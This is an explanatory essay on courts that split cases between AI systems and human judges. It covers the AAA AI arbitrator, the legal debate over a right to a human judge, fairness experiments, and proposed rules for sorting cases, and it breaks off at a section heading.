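# Mixed AI and human courts: when a human judge or jury must decide

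## What a mixed court is and how far courts have gone

In a mixed court, an AI system decides some cases or questions and humans decide the others. In the simplest version, the AI system decides routine cases. Human judges or citizens decide cases that depend on disputed facts, cases that could end in a penalty on a person, and any case in which a party asks for a human. The AI system is an "AI judge" if its output is the decision unless a human changes it. Parts of this design are already in use, though the example with the most detailed public rules comes from private arbitration, not a state court.

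### A parking fine from filing to decision

In an invented case, a city fines a driver $60 for leaving her van in a loading bay at 5:50 p.m. on a weekday. The bay is reserved for vehicles that are loading until 6 p.m., after which anyone may park there. The driver contests the fine through an online form, writing that she was carrying boxes into a shop and that scaffolding hid the sign. She attaches a photograph of the scaffolding and a note from the shopkeeper. The city replies with two photographs of the van, taken eighteen minutes apart, and the parking warden's entry of "no loading seen" for the same period.

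A human can get involved before the court does anything, because a city employee may read her statement and drop the fine. If nobody drops it, the case reaches the sorting stage, where the court assigns it to the AI judge or to a human. The court can sort cases by a fixed rule, or leave the sorting to a clerk or to the AI system, with a clerk checking some of the AI system's results.

If the driver had claimed only that she held a valid permit, the city's register would have settled the matter and the AI judge could have cancelled the fine the same afternoon. But her defence contains a disputed fact, meaning one that matters to the outcome and on which the parties' evidence conflicts. The shopkeeper's note contradicts the warden's entry, so the court should send the file to a human judge. If the sorting stage misses the conflict, either the driver or the city can make a request for a human,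 which moves the case, or a single question in it, away from the AI judge.

Suppose that neither side asks for a human judge, and the AI judge upholds the fine. The court might require a human to read and sign the decision before it goes out, or it might send the decision out unsigned and give the driver three weeks to object. An objection protects her much more if it leads to a fresh (*de novo*) hearing, where a human judge decides the case again without deferring to the earlier decision, than if a judge only looks for errors in the AI system's reasoning. Penal orders work in a similar way without AI. A penal order is a written conviction and sentence that becomes final unless the accused objects in time.

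The $60 fine also raises a problem because it is clearly a penalty, meaning a sanction intended to punish or deter rather than to compensate or repay. If a court reserves every penalty for humans, its AI judge can cancel parking fines but never confirm one, so the human judges save time only on the cases the city loses. If the court instead exempts small fines, it has to set the amount above which a human must decide.

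### What a court decides, and who can be said to decide it

Any case raises three questions: what happened, how the law applies to it, and what should follow. In the driver's case, the factual questions are whether she was loading and whether anyone could have read the sign. The legal questions are whether eighteen minutes inside a shop counts as loading and whether a hidden sign is binding. The court must then decide whether to uphold, cancel or reduce the fine.

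Because these questions can be decided separately, a mixed court can divide a single case between human and AI judges, as well as dividing a caseload. A human judge could find that the driver was loading, and the AI judge could then apply the rule and cancel the fine. Sir Geoffrey Vos is Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge of England and Wales. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), he suggested that machine decisions may start at the end of the sequence, with largely algorithmic tasks such as assessing damages for a personal injury or valuing shares in a shareholder dispute. Even these tasks are hard to separate fully from fact-finding, because the damages depend on how badly the injury has affected the person, which the parties may well dispute.

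The human side of a mixed court can be a single judge, a jury, or a mixed panel. A jury is a group of citizens who decide the verdict without a judge among them. Lay judges are citizens who deliberate and vote with professional judges, and together they form a mixed panel. The word "mixed" in "mixed panel" refers to the two kinds of judges, not to AI.

Much of the argument about AI in courts depends on the distinction between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions. A machine-made decision takes effect without a human having decided the case, while in a machine-assisted decision a human decides with the help of an AI system's research, summary or draft. Machine-made decisions are already common outside the courts. Vos cites the online marketplace eBay, which settles 60 million disputes a year between its users, reportedly 90 per cent with no human involved.

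Vos calls this distinction the problem he finds most difficult in this area, even though it is clear on paper, because an AI system produces its "assistance" far faster than a judge can check it. He imagines a judge with 1,000 decisions to approve, and thinks economic pressure will inevitably lead to approval of whatever the machine recommends. If that judge had 150 hours, to use an invented figure, each file would get nine minutes, including the time it takes to open the documents. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the problem worse, since a fluent draft gives a tired reader few reasons to question it.

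Allowing judges to use research tools but not decision tools also helps little, because the same product can do both jobs. Vos thinks there is probably no problem for the rule of law when a judge looks up the law with Harvey or Legora, two AI products for lawyers. But these products can also answer the ultimate question in the case. A judge who asks one of them for precedents on hidden parking signs can then ask it how to decide the case. A court could therefore drift from machine-assisted to machine-made decisions without changing its rules, while human judges continue to sign every decision.

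### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two parties agree to have a private arbitrator decide their dispute, and courts normally enforce the award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), announced a version in which an AI system does most of the work before the award is signed. The association, a not-for-profit founded in 1926, has administered more than eight million cases. It first offered the AI system for construction disputes. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards.

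Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, the claimant files online and pays $2,500. The respondent then has ten business days to agree to the process. If the respondent refuses, the claimant gets the fee back, and the case goes to the association's ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for it. If the respondent agrees, an AI system makes a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises.

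Everything after that happens in writing. The claimant has ten business days to submit arguments, exhibits and legal authority, the respondent then has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten more to reply. The AI system and the human arbitrator may consider only these submissions, so no one questions witnesses or inspects the building.

Next, the system summarises each side's claims, exhibits and law, and each side confirms or edits the summary. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the system then writes up the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties send comments for the human arbitrator to read. This is a real safeguard, because litigants usually learn that a judge didn't understand their argument only from the judgment, when it is too late to help.

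The AI system picks the human arbitrator from the association's national roster. A party may object on grounds such as bias, in which case the association removes the arbitrator and the system picks another. The arbitrator reviews and edits the system's statement of the key issues before the system analyses them, and can give feedback on the analysis. The system then drafts an award with brief reasons, which may include damages, legal fees and the division of costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, then signs the award. It is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, the parties may ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

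The parties see the summaries but never the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. A losing contractor therefore cannot tell how much of the draft the arbitrator changed.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published shortly before the tool's launch, maintained that every award remains the human arbitrator's and that the arbitrator is responsible for catching the system's mistakes. If arbitrators work that way, the awards are machine-assisted rather than machine-made. The phrase "preliminary decision" fits an AI judge somewhat better, because a preliminary decision stands unless somebody changes it. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) described the human's part as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing", and the 2026 edition adds "revising as needed". The addition helps a little, but it doesn't set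 a minimum amount of reading. *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, a commentary published on the legal news site Mondaq while the tool still took only construction cases, objected that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the human should review the submissions or the award.

According to the law firm Hinckley Allen, in *AI Arbitrator Is Paving the Way for the Future of Dispute Resolution*, the association aims for the system to match what a human arbitrator would decide in 75 to 85 per cent of cases. A system that hits this target would still depart from the human result in 15 to 25 cases out of every hundred, so much depends on the human review. Some of those departures may be harmless, since two human arbitrators would not always agree either, and judging the target fairly would require knowing how often they disagree. Still, if reviewers changed the outcome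 in only one or two cases in a hundred, it would be hard to believe that they were deciding the cases afresh. Hinckley Allen also reports that the association monitors where its arbitrators intervene, so it has the material to compare how often they do so with how often the system would be expected to depart from a human decision.

#### Which cases it takes

Accounts differ on which cases the tool covers, partly because its coverage has changed. The association's current page lists it as available for two-party, documents-only cases in both commercial and construction matters, so descriptions of it as construction-only are out of date.

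The value ceiling is less clear. Hinckley Allen, writing when the tool still took only construction cases, gave it as $25,000 and added that the association intended to raise it. By August 2026 Vos could not tell whether it was $25,000 or $50,000. The association's page states no ceiling, and neither do the 2025 rules or the 2026 rules, which apply to all two-party disputes that the association administers on the platform. The limit was probably $25,000 in the early months, but a party with a $60,000 claim cannot tell from the current rules whether it qualifies. The rules do let the association remove any case that it thinks does not fit the platform, so its staff decide whether borderline cases stay.

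The restriction to documents shapes the caseload more than the amount of money at stake does. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, observed that the restriction keeps out cases that depend on witness testimony or credibility. In October 2025, the association answered "Not yet" to the question of whether the tool suited complex or subjective cases.

A case decided on documents can still involve disputed facts. The driver's dispute is entirely on paper (her statement, the shopkeeper's note, the warden's entry and three photographs), but the outcome depends on whom to believe. Construction files can contain the same kind of conflict, as when a site diary records a delivery on Monday but the delivery slip is dated Thursday. A documents-only procedure means that no witnesses testify in person, but whether it also excludes factual disputes depends on how carefully someone screens the file.

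#### What it saves, and who objects

Based on its own early figures for simple cases, the association claims cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and a result 20 to 25 per cent sooner. The timetable in the rules is much of the reason a system that drafts awards so quickly doesn't save more time. The respondent's ten days to agree and the three rounds of submissions can take 40 business days, about eight weeks, before the parties have commented on anything, and faster drafting doesn't shorten that period. The only other stage that could be shortened is the human arbitrator's, which the rules already limit to five business days after the comments close.

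Vos seemingly sees no reason in principle why competent commercial parties should not agree to such a process. Hinckley Allen worries that a small subcontractor may find it accepted AI arbitration long before any dispute arose, in a clause it had no power to negotiate, since companies often present contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The firm also notes that no court has yet tested whether these awards are enforceable. *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) reported that California had moved a step closer to becoming the first state to prohibit arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI. How such a ban would treat the association's tool depends on whether an arbitrator who signs a draft has delegated the decision or made it, the question left open above.

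The American Arbitration Association also sells the Resolution Simulator, which involves no human arbitrator. One party uploads its papers and receives a simulated ruling to help it plan or settle. *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, the association's June 2026 explainer, warns readers not to confuse the simulator with the AI arbitrator. The two products may be technically similar, since the simulator runs on the AI arbitrator's underlying technology. But a simulated ruling binds nobody, so it is not a decision in the sense used here. It lacks the other party's consent and a human arbitrator's signature.

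### What state courts do

Private parties can agree to almost any procedure they like, but a state court binds people who never agreed to be there, so its use of the same software is more serious.

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares the use of AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States. The article, co-written by the Brazilian federal judge Isabela Ferrari, explains that courts want help because judges spend hours on electronic files that may run to hundreds of pages and differ in only a few details, and then write nearly identical judgments. Brazil, which has one of the highest litigation rates in the world, has gone furthest in building its own tools. Its courts keep digital records under strong central direction and are developing their own generative AI systems for core judicial work. The rules for these systems sort uses by risk, prohibiting some outright,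 such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend, and requiring safeguards for others.

Chinese courts have adopted AI on a large scale. The national Same Type Case Reference system finds similar past cases, analyses them and drafts judgments. Regional projects offer self-service mediation, bots that predict outcomes and what Ferrari and colleagues call "robojudges". American courts have held back. Early experience with risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, made them wary, as did the citations that lawyers' chatbots invented in court filings. The United States has no central body to impose a system, so it has scattered local pilots.

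Ferrari and colleagues also mention that some systems have cut case processing time by more than half. That figure comes from IBM, which has an interest in it, and a shorter processing time doesn't show whether the decisions were right.

It is unclear from this evidence whether any state court now issues machine-made decisions in contested cases. Ferrari and colleagues mostly describe tools that find cases, write drafts or deal with the public, and when a judge adopts a machine's draft, the decision is, at least formally, only machine-assisted. The Chinese "robojudges" are the most likely exception, but the name alone is not enough to tell. We would need to know whether a judge decides each case before the result takes effect and whether the cases are contested, because an automated order against a debtor who never replied is very different from a ruling between two people who give conflicting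 accounts.

Vos's lecture was partly a warning against letting AI decide court cases without the parties' consent, so he had reason to cite any court that had let AI decide, but he named none. His examples were eBay, the AI arbitrator, and a Chinese model for criminal sentencing which, he said, keeps a human in the loop. He called it inevitable that AI will become the judicial decision-maker "in some fields in some places", and he thought people would probably accept it for small disputes at first instance because of cost. He added that in most countries nobody has yet built the dedicated language models this would need, or tested them for reliability and bias.

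## Whether people have a right to a human judge

Neither of the two human rights treaties that lawyers usually cite on this question explicitly requires a human judge. Article 6 of the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a "fair and public hearing" before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" whenever a court decides a criminal charge or a person's civil rights and obligations. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, uses almost the same words and adds that the tribunal must be "competent". A state that wants an AI judge to decide cases without the parties' agreement has to show that a machine can be such a tribunal.

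### Whether a machine can be a tribunal

An AI judge could meet some of these requirements fairly easily. Its developers could test it on cases that human judges have already decided, which might show that it is competent for narrow kinds of dispute, and a parliament could establish it by statute. Making it independent is harder. Suppose the city that fined the driver in the loading bay also pays for the AI judge and decides when to update it. Changing one setting could then turn thousands of parking cases in the city's favour, without anyone having to pressure a judge.

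Farooqui, a law professor at the University of Sharjah, argues that an AI system remains a tool of the people who program and train it. This argument, which draws on earlier work by Marcin Górski, is one of the main objections to AI judges in Farooqui's 2026 article *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("the right to be judged by a human"), which is in English despite its Polish title. A statute could give a judicial council control of the system, but the AI judge would then be only as independent as the council and its software suppliers.

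The usual protections for judges, such as secure pay and tenure, don't help much with a machine either. *Robot Judge and the Right to a Fair Trial* (Zaradkiewicz, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Anna Bernzen's remark that an automatic system draws no salary and cannot retire, but that somebody can switch it off. The paper also discusses the German scholar Lydia Wolff, who would let only the legislature switch such a system on or off. Her rule would stop a minister from disabling the AI judge during an awkward case, though it leaves open who controls the training data.

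A fair hearing also requires the court to consider what the parties tell it. Zaradkiewicz, a judge of the Polish Supreme Court, argues that a judge must grasp the parties' arguments and weigh them before accepting or rejecting them, and that a system that merely receives submissions does not do this. But nobody can directly observe a human judge's understanding. Zaradkiewicz explains that the law presumes a court has considered the submissions, and that the decision must reflect this. If the written reasons are the evidence of this consideration, an AI judge that addressed the shopkeeper's note in detail would do better than a human judge who ignored it. His objection holds only if understanding matters in itself, not just for its effect on the decision.

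In an April lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) called the Article 6 question "massively difficult". In August he restated his view that an AI can "probably never" be an independent and impartial tribunal, and acknowledged that some people disagree.

Farooqui is more confident. He argues that both treaties already imply a human judge, because their drafters took one for granted and because current AI cannot supply reasoned judgment, empathy or accountability. The argument from history is weaker than it looks, since the drafters had no reason to question their assumption, and assuming a human judge is not the same as requiring one. But Farooqui has some institutional support. In 2021 the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents European lawyers, called for the law to guarantee a right to a human judge at every stage of proceedings. Margaret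 Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, told the General Assembly that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge".

Neither statement binds a court, and the European Court of Human Rights has not yet faced a case about an AI judge. The lawyers' campaign also suggests that they did not think the existing text was enough. Farooqui proposes a new protocol to the European Convention, or an official UN comment on Article 14, to make the requirement explicit. Shany (2023) instead treats the right to a human decision as a possible new human right and compares the case for it with the justifications given for earlier new rights.

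In *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, Zou and Lefley (2025) base their argument on human dignity, which they treat as a principle for interpreting Article 6. They take dignity to include protection from dehumanisation, which a person might suffer if no human heard or judged their case. They conclude that this "strongly suggests" keeping human judges at the core of the judicial process. This conclusion is more cautious than requiring a human judge in every case, and a court that left only routine cases to an AI judge might satisfy it.

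Wolff disagrees with the whole approach, at least for Germany. According to Zaradkiewicz, she argues that the German constitution permits a human judge without ruling out a machine. In her view, ordinary legislation could introduce machine judges, although a great many statutes would need amending. Zaradkiewicz thinks current constitutional rules exclude machine-made judgments on the merits, but he concedes that no provision of the Polish constitution explicitly requires a judge to be human.

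The two sides disagree less about mixed courts than they seem to. Farooqui sets six conditions for AI in courts: human final authority, transparency, the chance to contest a decision, legal accountability, non-discrimination and proportionality. The first requires a human judge to make or confirm the final decision in every proceeding. But under proportionality, he would accept automated preliminary decisions in small money claims and routine hearings, as long as human review is available on request. If nobody requests a review, the preliminary decision presumably stands without a human confirming it. Farooqui does not resolve this conflict, and the legality of a mixed court could depend on how it is resolved.

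Zaradkiewicz also accepts a preliminary machine determination that a judge reviews if a party asks, and gives electronic orders for payment as an example. German law already permits automated processing in this kind of procedure. So even the critics of AI judges would mostly accept a machine's decision on an uncontested debt, but they object to a machine making the final decision in a dispute.

### Legislation, consent and awards made by AI

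Vos thinks courts cannot bring in AI judges on their own authority, whatever the treaties require. He describes the right to a human decision in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases as so entrenched in the constitutional settlement that only legislation could change it. He expects such legislation to take time and cause disagreement, for example over whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

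Vos would also require the parties' freely given and fully informed consent to any machine-made judicial decision. He had explained in April that if a government uses AI to set someone's pension, she can challenge the result in court, but a final judicial decision is her last chance to assert her rights. This is a good reason to have a human at the end of the process but a weaker reason to have one at the beginning, because a driver who can still get a fresh hearing has not used up her last chance. His consent rule is therefore stricter than this argument requires. It may also protect people less over time, since he expects their agreement to become automatic.

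Even when both parties consent to a machine arbitrator, the loser may be able to challenge the award in court. The winner of an arbitration sometimes needs a court to make the loser pay. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts generally enforce foreign arbitral awards, but Article V(2)(b) lets a court refuse if enforcement would conflict with its country's public policy. Vos can imagine losing parties using this provision against awards made by machines, and thinks this risk may make such awards less attractive. New South Wales has a similar ground of challenge in its Commercial Arbitration Act 2010. In the UK, the loser might claim a serious irregularity under the Arbitration Act 1996, arguing that the way the winner obtained the award was contrary to public policy.

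Because each court applies its own country's policy, an award made wholly by AI might be enforceable in one country but not in another. The winner can better answer a challenge to enforcement if a human arbitrator has signed the award, as on the American Arbitration Association's awards. The loser could still argue that the arbitrator signed without really deciding the case, but would find that hard to prove without seeing the AI system's draft.

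### What EU law adds

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems that help judicial authorities apply the law to facts as high-risk. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from documents, fall outside this category. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. As Vos points out, this requirement doesn't prevent machines from advising judges.

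Farooqui reads the Act as a ban on fully automated adjudication, based on Recital 61, under which the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". A recital sets out the purpose of an EU law and helps courts interpret it, but does not create a prohibition by itself. The Act prohibits some uses of AI outright, and judging is not one of them. The recital would still count heavily against a government defending an AI judge with no human involved, because such a system would be hard to reconcile with effective human oversight.

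The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 report, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to courts and the second to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

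Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A court judgment has legal effects, so a machine-made judgment seems to fall within the article. But the right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore authorise an AI judge without breaching Article 22 if it included safeguards such as a way to obtain human review.

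The word "solely" limits the right further, because the article doesn't apply if a human takes a real part in the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticised the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of human review. The EU's Court of Justice filled part of this gap in December 2023, when it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people for lenders. It held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Farooqui infers that the court would probably find a fully automated judgment incompatible with EU fundamental rights. The SCHUFA ruling could matter even more for machine-assisted decisions. If a judge routinely adopts an AI system's draft, a losing party could argue that the draft was the decision, despite the judge's signature.

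### A human decision or a better one

Laws can change, so it also matters whether people ought to have this right. According to *The right to human decision*, the European Union, China, the United States and the African Union are among those that have endorsed some version of the right. Most of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which litigants cannot enforce.

In 2020, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the possible justifications for a right to a human judge and found none sufficient. He concluded that governments owe people better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, explains and supports Huq's argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*.

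Huq compares machines with the humans they would replace. Algorithms can be biased and hard to understand, but so can officials, and developers can in principle correct an algorithm's bias mathematically. Algorithms also often make fewer errors overall. He thinks the right response to a flawed algorithm is usually to improve it, because a human reviewer may be even less reliable. He also doubts that governments owe people reasons for every decision. The police stop people in the street, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, usually without explaining why.

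Huq makes a similar point about dignity. A defendant in a busy criminal court may stand in public while a stranger quickly judges her, possibly dislikes her, and discusses her failings. A machine's impersonal decision might be less humiliating. If people just prefer dealing with a human, Huq suspects that the preference is a product of its time and that their children may not share it. Coglianese adds that some people wait years for an administrative decision and might well prefer an automated one.

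These are serious arguments against assuming that a human decision is always better for the person concerned, but they are less convincing about what "better" means in a court. If an algorithm predicts that a defendant will miss her trial and the court releases her anyway, the court later finds out whether the prediction was right. But no later event will show whether the driver was loading her van. In many cases the only available test of an AI judge is how often it agrees with human judges. The American Arbitration Association's target for its AI arbitrator relies on this test, which can't show that a machine is better than the humans it imitates.

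Huq accepts that machines may do worse than humans in unusual cases and in choices about fundamental values. Wolff gives another reason to leave value choices to humans, and Zaradkiewicz endorses it. Thousands of judges interpret words like "reasonable" separately, and a higher court can correct those who go wrong. If one algorithm interpreted such words in every case, its designer would have enormous power over what the law means. The algorithm's greater consistency would make this worse, because every court would repeat the same mistake.

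Others think Huq's comparison leaves out something essential. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so pointing out human failings does not settle the matter. A related argument is that someone must be accountable for a judgment. When a court finds that the driver was lying, it makes an accusation as well as a prediction, and she can reasonably want to know who is accusing her. Farooqui points out that judges have to explain their decisions, face appeals, and can lose their jobs for misconduct. A machine can produce an explanation, and a higher court can overturn its decision, but nobody can discipline it.

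Huq's examples of unexplained decisions do not defeat this argument. A police officer who gives no reason for a stop is still an identifiable person who made it. Juries are a harder case, because jurors usually give no reasons and nobody can dismiss them for a bad verdict. A government could also name an official to answer for the AI judge's decisions. But if that official belongs to the government, the tribunal loses its independence. If the official is a judge who hasn't looked at the case, she can answer for the system but not for the finding that the driver lied.

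Who demands accountability also matters. Farooqui reports that Chinese officials insist that a human approve every judgment, partly because the Supreme People's Court wants a judge it can hold responsible when something goes wrong. This makes the judge answerable to superiors, which does little to help a litigant who doubts the court's independence.

Farooqui also weakens his own case when he considers a future in which AI reasons as well as humans do. He would still keep human review, but admits that it would be largely a symbolic formality. A judge who performs a formality cannot answer for the result in any serious sense. The argument from answerability therefore supports having a human actually decide whenever a party disputes the result, but gives little support to requiring a judge to sign every file. Huq's argument is strongest against forcing a slow human hearing on someone who would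 rather have an answer the same afternoon.

### What people consider fair

Supporters of human judges often claim that people would not accept a machine's judgment as fair. This matters because people are more willing to obey the law if they think its procedures are fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested the claim in two experiments with Americans recruited online.

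In the first, in September 2020, each of 1,710 participants read one short story about a man called John Smith. Depending on the version, John wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter, and he always lost. The experimenters randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, describing both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing, which in the algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. The decision was either intelligible, with a flowchart that let anyone see how much each factor mattered, or too complex to explain simply. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

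The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story, with 5,086 participants. The average effects on the fairness rating were very similar:

| Change in the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Intelligible decision instead of an unintelligible one | +0.305 | +0.295 |

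People saw the algorithm as less fair, but the difference was modest, at roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings vary), calculated from the published standard errors. The type of case mattered more. In the first experiment, when a human decided, participants rated the bail and sentencing procedures more than a point higher than the refund procedure.

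A hearing and an intelligible decision made both human judges and algorithms seem fairer, with no statistically significant difference in the size of the benefit. Adding both features to every procedure would therefore leave the gap roughly unchanged, and it closes only if the AI judge offers something that the human judge does not. In the second experiment, the two features together raised perceived fairness by about 0.58 points, almost exactly the gap between the algorithm and the human judge. An AI judge that heard the driver and explained its decision clearly might therefore seem about as fair to her as a human who decided on paper and gave no intelligible explanation. This comparison is realistic for small claims, since a busy human court may offer little more.

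Chen and colleagues also found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than beliefs about whether the judge understood John or gave him a voice. If this exploratory finding is right, reliable evidence of accuracy could shrink the gap, which would support Huq's suspicion that the preference for humans is temporary. The finding also fits poorly with the idea that people mainly want empathy.

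The first experiment found no statistically significant evidence that people object to an algorithm more in sentencing than in a refund dispute. It therefore gives little support to the argument that only humans should decide penalties because the public prefers it, though with about 570 people per story it could have missed a moderate difference. The participants were also judging a stranger's case, and someone facing prison might react quite differently. The experiment took place before ChatGPT made it common to talk with an AI system.

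In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair than a human judge. But the gap disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny.

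Human review removed the whole gap among white and conservative participants but only part of it among Black liberals, so a court that looked only at average approval would overlook people who still distrusted the process. Chen and colleagues also warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a badly flawed system look legitimate. A court could win over most of the public by having a judge glance at each draft, but the losing party would still not get the human decision that Vos and Farooqui think the law requires.

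## Sorting cases between the AI judge and a human

Critics and supporters of AI judges mostly agree that machines are better suited to routine cases than to unusual ones, so a mixed court has to tell the two apart. It has to do this early, from a claim form, a few documents and any reply from the other side. Sending a routine case to a human judge wastes an hour or so of her time, but if a difficult case goes to the AI judge, nobody may notice the mistake, because the case can end without a human reading it.

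### What a court can sort by

The easiest way to sort cases is by subject matter. A statute could give the AI judge parking fines and unpaid invoices and keep child custody for humans. A clerk can apply such a rule by reading the title of the claim, and the parties know in advance who will decide. But cases with the same title can be very different. One parking fine may depend on an entry in the city's register, and another on conflicting evidence.

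A limit on the sum at stake is just as easy to apply, and it also caps the harm from any single wrong decision. But the sum is a poor measure of how much a case matters. A company may not notice the loss of $400 that a tenant needs for food, and a finding that the tenant wrecked a flat can hurt her long after she has paid. Poorer people's disputes also tend to involve smaller sums, so a court that sorted only by value would send more of their cases to the AI judge.

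Another option is to give the AI judge every case that nobody contests. If a customer admits she owes the money, there is no evidence to weigh. Silence is harder to interpret, because a person who doesn't answer may agree with the claim, never have received it, or be too ill to respond.

Sir Robert Buckland, the UK's justice secretary from 2019 to 2021, describes the Single Justice Procedure in England and Wales in *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System* (2025). Prosecutors use it to charge adults by post with minor offences that cannot lead to prison, such as speeding or not paying for a television licence. The accused has 21 days to respond. If she pleads guilty or doesn't reply, a single magistrate decides the case from the written evidence, without a hearing. Prosecutors brought about 3.1 million cases this way between April 2019 and September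 2023. In 2024 the Evening Standard found that one of the accused was a pensioner with Alzheimer's who owed the vehicle licensing agency £3.34.

These cases show that when a court sorts cases by whether the defendant replies, the people least able to reply get the least attention. A human magistrate decides them, so they are not evidence about AI judges. Buckland blames the people who run the procedure rather than its design, but a design that relies on overworked people to notice a vulnerable defendant is also at fault when they don't.

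A court could therefore make a party's vulnerability a separate reason to send the case to a human, but it would have to find out about the vulnerability first. The former Lord Chief Justice Lord Thomas complained that prosecutors in the Single Justice Procedure routinely failed to read the letters in which defendants explained their difficulties. Software could read every letter, but it can't detect an illness that nobody mentions.

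Court records leave out a good deal even when the court has held a hearing. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they generated all the simple decision trees (short series of questions about matters such as age, charges and criminal record) that predicted the decisions well. Every one of these trees got the same decisions wrong in between 2 and 33 per cent of a magistrate's cases. When the researchers read the papers for a sample of these decisions, each one was explained by a recording error, charges outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database did not contain. A sorter that used only the database could not have flagged those details.

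Sorting cases by whether the facts are disputed best fits the reason for having a human judge, since it picks out the cases in which somebody has to decide whom to believe. It also takes the most work, because a person or a machine has to read and understand the whole file.

### Four tiers and six rules

Buckland combines several of these methods. Trained legal professionals, helped by AI tools, would place each case in one of four tiers:

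| Tier | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A human | Serious crimes, constitutional challenges, cases involving minors or people with mental health concerns |
| 1 | A human, with AI research and analysis | Moderate criminal offences, civil claims above a set sum, employment disputes |
| 2 | An AI system, with human oversight | Minor traffic cases, small claims |
| 3 | An AI system alone, with a right to human review | Uncontested parking fines, automatic statutory penalties |

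Tier 1 decisions are machine-assisted and Tier 3 decisions are machine-made. Tier 2 is harder to classify because its description doesn't specify whether a human must approve each decision. Buckland suggests elsewhere that judges should review a random sample of minor civil claims, which implies that most decisions on those claims would take effect without a judge's review.

He also proposes six rules for the AI systems. "Algorithmic humility" requires a system to recognise cases outside its competence. "Opt-in consent" makes the automated route voluntary, at least at first. "Contextual sensitivity" requires the system to look for patterns across cases, and "continuous human oversight" requires audits, random checks and appeals to human judges. "Ethical transparency" means explanations a defendant can follow. "Adaptive learning" allows the system to improve from feedback, but legal experts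 must test and approve any significant change.

Most of the triggers that move a case to a human after the initial sorting come from the rules on humility and context. If a defendant's statement in a Tier 2 case suggests mental health concerns, the case goes straight to Tier 0. A case also goes to a human if the defendant argues that parking signs are unclear to people with poor sight, even if the fine is only £60. In another of Buckland's examples, a man contests a driving ban for drink-driving because he was rushing his dangerously ill wife to a nearby hospital. The system should flag his case when it detects words such as "emergency" or "hospital" in his statement.

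Word lists like this are easy to check, but they can miss cases described in other words. A man who wrote that his wife couldn't breathe would have used neither word. A modern language model would probably flag his statement anyway, but then the court would be relying on the model's reading instead of a list that anyone can inspect.

Triggers based on patterns are more promising, because a computer can compare thousands of cases while a judge may see only one. For example, a sudden rise in speeding tickets at one location could mean the camera is faulty. Each driver's case might look undisputed, since few drivers can prove that a camera was wrong. A human who investigated the whole group could find a problem that can't be seen in any single case. Buckland observes that courts currently depend on individual judges' anecdotal experience to notice such patterns.

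The tiers sort cases mainly by subject and seriousness, so a small claim full of contradictory testimony would start in Tier 2. It would stay there unless the system detected that the case was beyond its limits, and requiring software to detect its limits doesn't make it able to do so.

### The summary judgment test

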